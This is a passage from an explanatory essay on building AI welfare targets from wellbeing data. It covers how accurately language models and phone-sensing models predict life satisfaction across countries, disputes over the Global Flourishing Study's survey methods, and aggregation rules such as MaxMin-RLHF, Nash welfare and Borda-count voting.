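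GPT, Llama and Gemma were given nothing about the in-between conditions, but their predictions shifted steadily as the wording moved from unicorns to dinosaurs, while Claude's changed only slightly. When the researchers swapped which condition the papers linked to satisfaction, the pattern reversed. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no such pattern.

The experiment shows that three of the models extend a finding to things described in similar words. That could cause mistakes about real people, for instance if a model predicts that whatever is associated with success is also associated with satisfaction. But a person who knew nothing about unicorns or dragons might reasonably guess the same way, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about why the models overrated education.

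The researchers also tried to correct one of the largest errors. Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more so. When the researchers added a statement to the prompt that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower life satisfaction than many other regions, Claude predicted significantly lower satisfaction in all four countries. Its errors there fell substantially but did not disappear. Its errors also changed in regions the added statement did not mention, including Latin America.

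This repair has limited use because someone had to survey these countries to know that the statement was true, and a developer could use those surveys directly. A statement about a whole region also doesn't show how Kenya differs from Ethiopia.

### Tests of models from 2026

The 64-country study used small or openly available models that newer ones have since overtaken. Powdthavee ran a similar test in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It covered 93,901 people in 66 countries and used the survey's own 1–10 scale.

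The predictions still varied too little. Among people at the same income level, answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 in the survey, but only 0.86 in GPT's predictions and 0.90 in Claude's. Gemini came closest, at 1.64. Predictions from the regressions that Powdthavee fitted for comparison also varied too little, so the problem is not unique to language models. The models ran with different settings, some with reasoning switched off, so ranking them is risky.

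The newer models predicted the relationship between income and satisfaction well. Satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income scale in the survey, and by 0.24 to 0.28 points in the predictions. The models also reproduced the fact that poorer people's answers varied more. They broadly identified which income groups contained the most people with very low satisfaction, but often misjudged how many there were. A charity could use such predictions to decide where to look for people who need help, but not to set its budget.

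Powdthavee examined how the spread of satisfaction changes with income in each country. The models matched these patterns only moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. Powdthavee did not compare countries' average satisfaction, so the study does not show whether newer models still make countries look too similar.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would answer ten survey questions, one of them about happiness. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions on a map of cultural values, but they lagged several years behind, understated how much countries had changed and rarely reproduced reversals. If predictions of wellbeing have the same faults, a target built from them could miss a sudden decline in a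 country's wellbeing.

Evidence on topics other than wellbeing is mixed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares GPT-5's predictions with people's ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. GPT-5 predicted well which behaviours people within a society would approve of more (an average correlation of .86), but only weakly which societies would approve more of a given behaviour (.27). By contrast, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models accurately predicted how much support people around the world think climate action has.

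Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined where a model's information about countries comes from, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries and two small open models, mainly Qwen 2.5-7B. Given only people's age and sex, Qwen produced country averages that were unrelated to the real ones (a typical correlation of −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding details such as education, work and politics did not consistently improve it.

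Qwen's predictions therefore seem to reflect a general expectation tied to each country's name and to depend little on the rest of a profile. Within countries, its predictions had almost no relation to individual answers. Correlations were only about 0.14 for life satisfaction and happiness, which were among the best predicted. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave far more accurate estimates of country averages, with a typical error of 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen. Larger models may do better, but a developer should check that they are more accurate than the neighbours' average before using them to estimate results for a country without survey data.

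### Students' phones in eight countries

Sensor-based models learn from behaviour rather than text, so they might depend less on culture. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 678 university students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. In the autumn of 2020, the students reported their mood 329,974 times on a five-point scale. Their phones recorded data such as movement, location, app use and nearby wifi networks.

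In the simpler of two tests, the models had to distinguish negative moods from neutral and positive ones. The score is how often a model picks out the negative report from a random pair in which only one is negative. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows average scores for models with and without earlier mood reports from the people they were tested on.

| Where the training data came from | No reports from the person | Some reports from the person |
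|---|---|---|
| The same country | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| One other country | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Seven other countries | 0.51 | Not tested separately |
| All eight countries together | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The models were useless for people whose own reports they lacked, even in the country where they were trained. Their failure in other countries is therefore not evidence about the effect of culture. Training on seven countries instead of one did not help.

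Country began to matter once the models had some of a person's reports. Adding these reports raised the score above the impersonal model's by 0.34 in the home country but by only 0.19 abroad, a little over half as much. Models also transferred better within Europe. With personal data, the Italian model scored 0.76 in Denmark and 0.78 in the UK but no more than 0.70 in any country outside Europe.

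The same behaviour can mean different things in different places. Cycling was associated with good moods in Denmark, where it is a common way to get around. In Mongolia, students sent 90% of their positive reports from home but only 67% of their negative ones, while in Mexico the two shares were much closer. If a model learned from the Mongolian data to link being away from home with low mood, that link would do little to help it predict mood in Mexico.

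The scores for models that used personal data probably exaggerate how well those models detect mood. The researchers trained on half of a person's reports and tested on the other half, so both halves may include reports from the same afternoon. A model that identifies a person from their phone habits can also score well by predicting that person's usual mood, without detecting changes in it. The Danish and Mexican samples had only 24 and 20 students, and the pandemic kept most participants at home. The size of the gap between countries is therefore uncertain.

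According to *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026), recent studies have found that country-specific or partly personalised models often outperform global ones. This is discouraging for a developer who wants to measure wellbeing everywhere, because personalising a model requires people to report how they feel. Personalisation therefore works only for people willing to report, and it cannot make up for a complete lack of reports from a country.

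### Wearables in new populations

Researchers have done less to test wearable models on new populations. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, a systematic review, found promising accuracy, but most of the evidence came from testing models on the datasets used to develop them, and rigorous tests on outside data were scarce. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) describes earlier mobile-sensing research in which models performed poorly whether the training and test data came from the same country or different ones. As with the students' phones, the first difficulty may be predicting for any new person, whatever their country.

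Missing data can make a model trained on wearable data look more general than it is. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* describes a model for outpatients with depression and mostly healthy people. The researchers required participants to have at least 50% of the data for each kind of measurement, which excluded many people, especially patients. The excluded patients were slightly younger and less severely depressed than those who remained. The model therefore learned mainly from the contrast between clearly depressed and healthy people, and may be less accurate for the many people in between. It also compares people with one another and does not predict when someone's mood will change.

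Narrow recruitment adds to the problem. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* studied only college students with iPhones. Much larger datasets may help. Narayanswamy and colleagues suggest that their wearable model, if trained on the varied routines of millions of people, could ignore irrelevant differences in lifestyle and keep bodily signals that mean the same thing across populations. This seems more likely to work for heart rate or sleep than for mood, which the model must still learn from questionnaires.

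### Predicting what would make people better off

A welfare target has to guide choices between actions, so a developer needs to know how an action would change people's wellbeing, not only how satisfied they are now. A model can predict one well and the other badly. Suppose average satisfaction in a country would be 6.2 with a job programme and 6.0 without it. One model predicts 5.7 with it and 5.5 without it, and another predicts 6.1 in both cases. The second model is closer to both averages, but only the first predicts that the programme adds 0.2 points.

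In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy using an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment had tested 11 ways of changing what people believe and do about climate change. Three language models predicted each participant's responses, and the researchers compared them with regressions.

On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24 to 26 points, only slightly more than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their predictions of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10). Only Chile, China and Portugal were among the ten countries GPT-4o mini predicted most accurately on both measures.

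Choosing the prompt that best matched people's responses could make predicted effects less accurate. Showing the models examples from similar participants gave the best match but increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Asking the models to reason from people's values and beliefs to their behaviour reduced the error in eight of nine cases, but someone choosing by best match would not have chosen this prompt.

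The models erred partly because they overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among the participants but 0.39 in GPT's basic predictions. A model of wellbeing might make a similar mistake by predicting that people who approve of exercise will take it up when encouraged.

Li and Ji studied climate attitudes rather than wellbeing, and used small, older models. Larger models may predict effects better. Wang cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of treatments in 70 nationally representative US survey experiments. But Powdthavee notes that the models in that research were better at ranking effects than at estimating their sizes. A system that weighs one person's gain against another's needs accurate estimates of size.

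No one has run the corresponding test for life satisfaction across dozens of countries. Powdthavee changed only the stated income in 2,000 respondents' profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.15 points for each step up the income scale. The survey's figure is higher, at 0.22, but richer and poorer people differ in many ways besides income, so it cannot settle whether the prediction is right. Only an experiment that gave people more money could show whether their satisfaction would rise by as much as predicted.

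## Ways of building a target meant to represent everyone

Models predict poorly for countries that supplied no reports, so a developer who wants a target that represents everyone has to collect reports from everywhere and then decide how to combine them. Researchers have used or proposed several designs, each of which removes some of the errors described so far but leaves others.

| Design | What it assumes | Main cost | Error that remains |
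|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled target | Corrections for participation and scale use work everywhere | Random samples and calibration questions in every country | Whatever the corrections miss |
| One target per country | Reports are comparable within a country | Enough reports from each country | Arbitrary weights when countries are combined |
| Worst-off group first | Levels are comparable between groups | A reliable estimate for every group | Mistakes about who is worst off |
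| Several measures side by side | The chosen measures cover what matters | More questions for each respondent | No rule for trading one measure against another |
| Voting on options | Each person can say which option is better for them | Comparisons from a fair sample of people | Strength of preference, and who votes |

### One pooled target

The most direct design is to treat humanity as a single population. The developer draws a random sample in every country, corrects for differences in how people use the response scale, and fits one model to all the answers.

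Sampling is the easier half of building a target that represents everyone. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a random sample of 1,000 people gives a country's average with a margin of error of about 0.12 points, however large the country is. Sampling 200 countries this way would take 200,000 people, about as many as the Global Flourishing Study recruited in 22 countries. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that human feedback representing the whole world would take 10 to 100 million samples, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 that developers typically collect. That is far more than national averages require, although a model that has to learn the reactions of many small groups to many situations would certainly need more than 200,000.

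The explanation of why developers recruit so narrowly is more convincing. Annotators with similar backgrounds tend to agree, which makes the data look clean. Adding people from other cultures makes it look noisier, and a developer who smooths out that noise pulls the model back towards the majority's views.

Even well-designed samples have flaws. The Flourishing Study weighted its Argentine sample using the 2010 census, so its data overrepresent people with little education compared with the 2022 census. Only 23% of participants in Hong Kong answered the second wave, compared with 90% in China. A developer collecting reports through an app or a wearable would also have to give devices to people who lack them, as All of Us did.

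Differences in how people use rating scales are harder to correct for than self-selection, and a pooled target depends completely on correcting them. Benjamin and colleagues tested their calibration questions on American online workers, and nobody knows how well the questions work in poorer countries.

### One target per country

The Flourishing Study's researchers avoid much of this problem by analysing each country separately. *Demographic variation in self-rated physical health across 22 countries* explains that they considered it "not tenable" to assume that the questions work the same way everywhere. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* (Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researchers first calculate a result within each country, such as the average score of married people, and then combine the results in a random-effects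 meta-analysis, which treats them as draws from a wider distribution of possible countries. Because the results differ between countries much more than sampling error would explain, each country gets almost the same weight. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers weight countries by adult population.

The choice of weights makes an enormous difference to how much some countries count.

| Share of the total weight | Every country counts equally | Every adult counts equally | Every respondent counts equally |
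|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.5% | 39.6% | 6.3% |
| United States | 4.5% | 10.7% | 19% |
| Japan | 4.5% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Sweden | 4.5% | 0.3% | 7.4% |

A developer who simply merged all the responses would give Sweden more weight than India, because the study happened to recruit more Swedes.

The weights can change what a model learns about marriage, for example. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a 12-question index that runs from 0 to 10. With countries weighted almost equally, married people average 7.34 and single people 6.92, a gap of 0.42. But married people score lower than single people in India, by 0.39 points, and in Tanzania, by 0.35. By a rough calculation that assumes the same gap in each of the other 20 countries, weighting every adult equally reduces the overall gap to about 0.14. These group differences do not show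 the effect of marriage. Still, a system that used the pooled figure to advise Indians would rely on a pattern that is reversed in India.

Analysing each country separately does not make the results comparable. In *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) call their country figures "only partially comparable" and report signs of low loadings for many questions in India, Kenya and Tanzania. The Indian marriage gap in latent wellbeing may therefore be larger than 0.39, in which case even the population-weighted average understates India's influence.

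Countries are also a crude way to divide people. The Satisfaction With Life Scale worked differently across languages within several countries, so a single target for Canada or the Philippines might mix answers that are not comparable. Dividing people into smaller groups would help, but each group would need its own sample.

### The 2026 dispute over the Flourishing Study

The economist David Blanchflower has sharply criticised the study, partly for publishing practices such as reporting the same results in several papers. His criticism of survey mode, meaning whether people answer by phone or online, matters more for a welfare target. In *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates*, Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui found that phone interviews tended to produce higher wellbeing scores in the study, and they argue that this substantially weakens both its comparisons between countries and its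 pooled results. Blanchflower and Bryson (2026) report in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode* that young people express much more distress than older people in web surveys, but that the difference is far smaller in phone surveys.

VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, agree that mode probably affects the results, but point out that its effect is hard to estimate because nobody assigned people to phone or web at random. Gallup, which collected the data, used phones more in poorer countries and with older people. VanderWeele and colleagues regard the study as 23 linked studies, counting China, which joined later. They expect mode to distort results less when researchers follow people over time within a country, because participants keep the same mode from year to year.

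This defence seems right for changes over time, but it is weaker for comparisons between age groups, even within one country. If older people mostly answer by phone and younger people online, a higher average among older people could be partly an effect of answering by phone. Analysing each country separately removes differences in survey mode only where everyone in the country used the same mode.

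### Choosing weights between countries

A system that serves only one country may never need to combine targets, but one that allocates money or attention across countries does, so it again faces the problem of comparing scales. Suppose such a system must choose between three policies for two countries. The larger country has 75 million people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The smaller has 25 million, whose answers have a standard deviation of 3 points. The Flourishing Study found a similar difference in answers to its question about purpose in life, with standard deviations of 1.67 in Indonesia and 2.99 in India.

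| | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reported gain, larger country | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average reported gain, smaller country | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score if every reported point counts equally | 0.375 | **0.400** | 0.350 |
| Score if every person counts equally, in standard deviations | **0.250** | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| Score if every country counts equally | 0.250 | 0.400 | **0.500** |

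Each way of weighting leads to a different policy. The first adds up everyone's reported gains as they stand, so people who use more of the scale have more influence. The second divides each country's gains by the spread of its answers before averaging over people. Padgett and colleagues similarly use each country's standard deviations to put associations in common units before pooling them. The third gives each person in the smaller country three times the weight of a person in the larger one.

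Dividing by the standard deviation can correct for differences in the loading without calibration questions, but only if wellbeing is equally spread out in every country, which we can't tell from the scores. If b is half as large in one country, both the reported gain and the standard deviation halve, apart from noise, so their ratio stays the same. But if the standard deviation is twice as large in the smaller country because some people there live very well and others very badly, dividing by it wrongly halves their gains relative to everyone else's.

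### Protecting the worst-off

An average can rise while a small group does worse. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The training objective is

maximise over π: [minimum over groups u of F(u, π)] − β × D(π, π₀)

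Here π is the model's way of answering, and F(u, π) is the average reward that group u would give those answers. D measures how far π has moved from the original model, π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Improving the answers for a group that is already well served does not increase this objective.

Applied to wellbeing, the rule would stop a system from making one group miserable to please another. It would also stop a group from losing influence just because few of its members report, as long as the developer has enough reports to estimate the group's wellbeing. But the minimum covers only the groups in the data, so the rule doesn't protect a group if none of its members report.

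The rule also needs comparable levels, which are the hardest thing to get from wellbeing reports. Suppose people in the larger country report an average of 6 and people in the smaller one 5. Policy R then raises the lowest average the most, from 5 to 5.8. But if people in the smaller country habitually answer 2 points lower than equally well-off people in the larger one, their true average is 7 on the larger country's scale. The larger country is then worse off, and the rule should choose policy P, which does nothing for the smaller one. An error in one country's intercept can therefore move the choice from one extreme to the other, whereas intercepts cancel when a developer adds up gains.

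Small groups make this worse. If 100 groups all had an average wellbeing of 6, and each estimate had a typical sampling error of 0.5, the lowest estimate would be about 4.7 by chance alone. A system that served the lowest-scoring group first would choose it because of sampling error.

One compromise, which economists call Nash welfare, is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

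Multiplying the groups' gains over their present situations has the further advantage that differences in intercepts and loadings between the groups' wellbeing reports don't affect the ranking of policies. Intercepts cancel when the gains are calculated, and halving all of one group's gains halves every policy's score, which leaves their order unchanged. In the earlier choice between policies U and V, the product of the two groups' reported gains is 0.25 for U and 0.16 for V, so U, the better policy, ranks first without any correction for scale use.

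Nash welfare ignores how large one group's gains are compared with another's. Raising one group's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising another's from 1 to 2. The product of the gains also stops making sense if a policy leaves any group worse off, so Nash welfare may suit choices between policies that help everyone to some degree, but not decisions that impose real losses. The developer still has to weight groups by their share of the population instead of their share of the data.

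### Keeping several measures

A developer could also track life satisfaction, affect, meaning and relationships separately instead of reducing wellbeing to one number. Blanchflower and the Global Flourishing Study's researchers disagree most about this. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study*, Blanchflower (2026) complains that the country papers report 68 variables without identifying which ones matter, and suggests that two could show the main patterns, since almost all the wellbeing measures in the American data improve with age.

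VanderWeele and colleagues reply that different measures often give conflicting results. Across countries, life evaluation rises with income per person, but the sense that life has meaning falls. Someone who looked only at life evaluation would conclude that economic growth does not harm wellbeing. The choice of measures also changes rankings. When VanderWeele and colleagues add two questions about financial worries to their flourishing index, Brazil falls from 9th to 15th of the 22 countries and Sweden rises from 18th to 13th.

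The evidence strongly supports using several measures. But Blanchflower's complaint, which VanderWeele calls "perhaps reasonable" in *Exploring the Nuances of Well-Being*, still applies to a system that has to act. Such a system could make only changes that worsen none of the measures. With six unrelated measures, each as likely to rise as to fall, only one change in 64 would raise them all. Real measures tend to move together, so more changes would be allowed, but the rule would still block many that most people want. Any less cautious rule has to specify how much meaning is worth a point of life satisfaction, which amounts to combining the measures.

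Separate measures may be more useful as checks than as targets. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant to collect more hearts, they could see what it was losing from its helpfulness scores and its rate of follow-up questions. A developer could optimise gently for one measure and stop when another begins to fall. The choice of measures still matters. VanderWeele and colleagues concede that asking everyone the same questions may miss what matters most in a particular country, and that Western perspectives have shaped the questions they ask.

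### Voting instead of adding

Voting avoids comparing people's rating scales. If each person only says which of two options is better for them, how generously they would rate each option doesn't matter.

Developers already do something like this, usually without choosing a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes training language models on conflicting human judgements as an implicit social choice. Halpern and colleagues find that a standard reward model ranks answers by how often people would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, provided it has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer its own score. This ranking is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them.

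The result of a Borda count depends on which alternatives people see. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. With only these two options, A wins. Suppose we then add a near copy of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. If each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, A gets 120 points and B gets 140. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near copies of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, show that giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others can prevent it, but someone must first decide what counts as similar.

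Voting also doesn't record how much people care. If a policy makes 60 people slightly better off and 40 much worse off, it still wins 60 to 40. A single comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one, because both can produce a vote of about 50 to 50. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions. For example, if people are asked the same question twice, those who are indifferent give the same answer only about half the time, while those with strong preferences nearly always do.

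Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other model's. If preferences run in a circle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes the three answers instead of arbitrarily picking one. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes one comparison and people's choices closely track small differences in what they value, no method has a smaller worst-case loss of average welfare. The worst-case loss under standard reward learning is at least twice as large. But the proof puts everyone's utility on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes that utilities can be compared between people, an assumption that voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

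These are mathematical results about simplified voters, and they do not show that a system trained this way would make anyone's life better. Voting also does not correct for self-selection, because only the people who take part determine the outcome.

### Stated principles and who writes them

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues for relying less on human data. It distinguishes empirical alignment, which fits a system to observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to principles stated in advance. Its case against empirical alignment starts from errors long known to survey statisticians, such as unrepresentative samples and respondents' tendency to agree. Of the errors it lists, only random sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. People may also change in response to a system that learned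 from them, so the system can make its own target out of date.

Rodemann and colleagues particularly object to building these errors into a model before release, because the errors then become hard to separate from everything else the model has learned. They would rather developers who use observed behaviour inspect the trained model and correct it afterwards. They also argue that people are better at recognising sound principles than at following them. For example, people agree that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, yet they often violate this rule when they face many options. A system that copied their choices would reproduce these violations.

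The diagnosis fits wellbeing data closely, but the remedy is incomplete. A target can fully satisfy the rule about x, y and z and still give one group's wellbeing 18 times as much weight as another's. Rodemann and colleagues' own demonstration also depends on human judgement to be persuasive. They compared two ways of generating text and found that people preferred the one that did better on a stated standard of coherence and variety over the one whose output more closely resembled human writing.

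Principles seem best suited to questions that data cannot answer, such as whether every person should count equally, but they cannot show whether a lonely pensioner is happier after a walk in the park. Rodemann and colleagues favour a middle ground, and note that training on observed preferences can make smaller models perform well at a specific task.

The people who write the principles are also self-selected, at least as much as the users of a mood app. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a written "constitution" for an AI system is made by combining people's views, and someone must still decide what to do when its principles conflict.

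Developers have tried asking the public. In a 2023 exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. The exercise consulted far more people than a company's policy team would have, and the organisers recruited participants to resemble US adults in age, gender, income and region. But matching a sample on four characteristics has the same weakness as weighting by them, since people willing to spend time writing rules for a chatbot may want different rules from those who are not.

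Nobody outside the United States had a vote either. That probably matters little for a principle such as giving every person equal weight, which people in many countries would support, but much more for a principle about what makes a life go well, since even the ideal level of life satisfaction differs between Germany and Japan.
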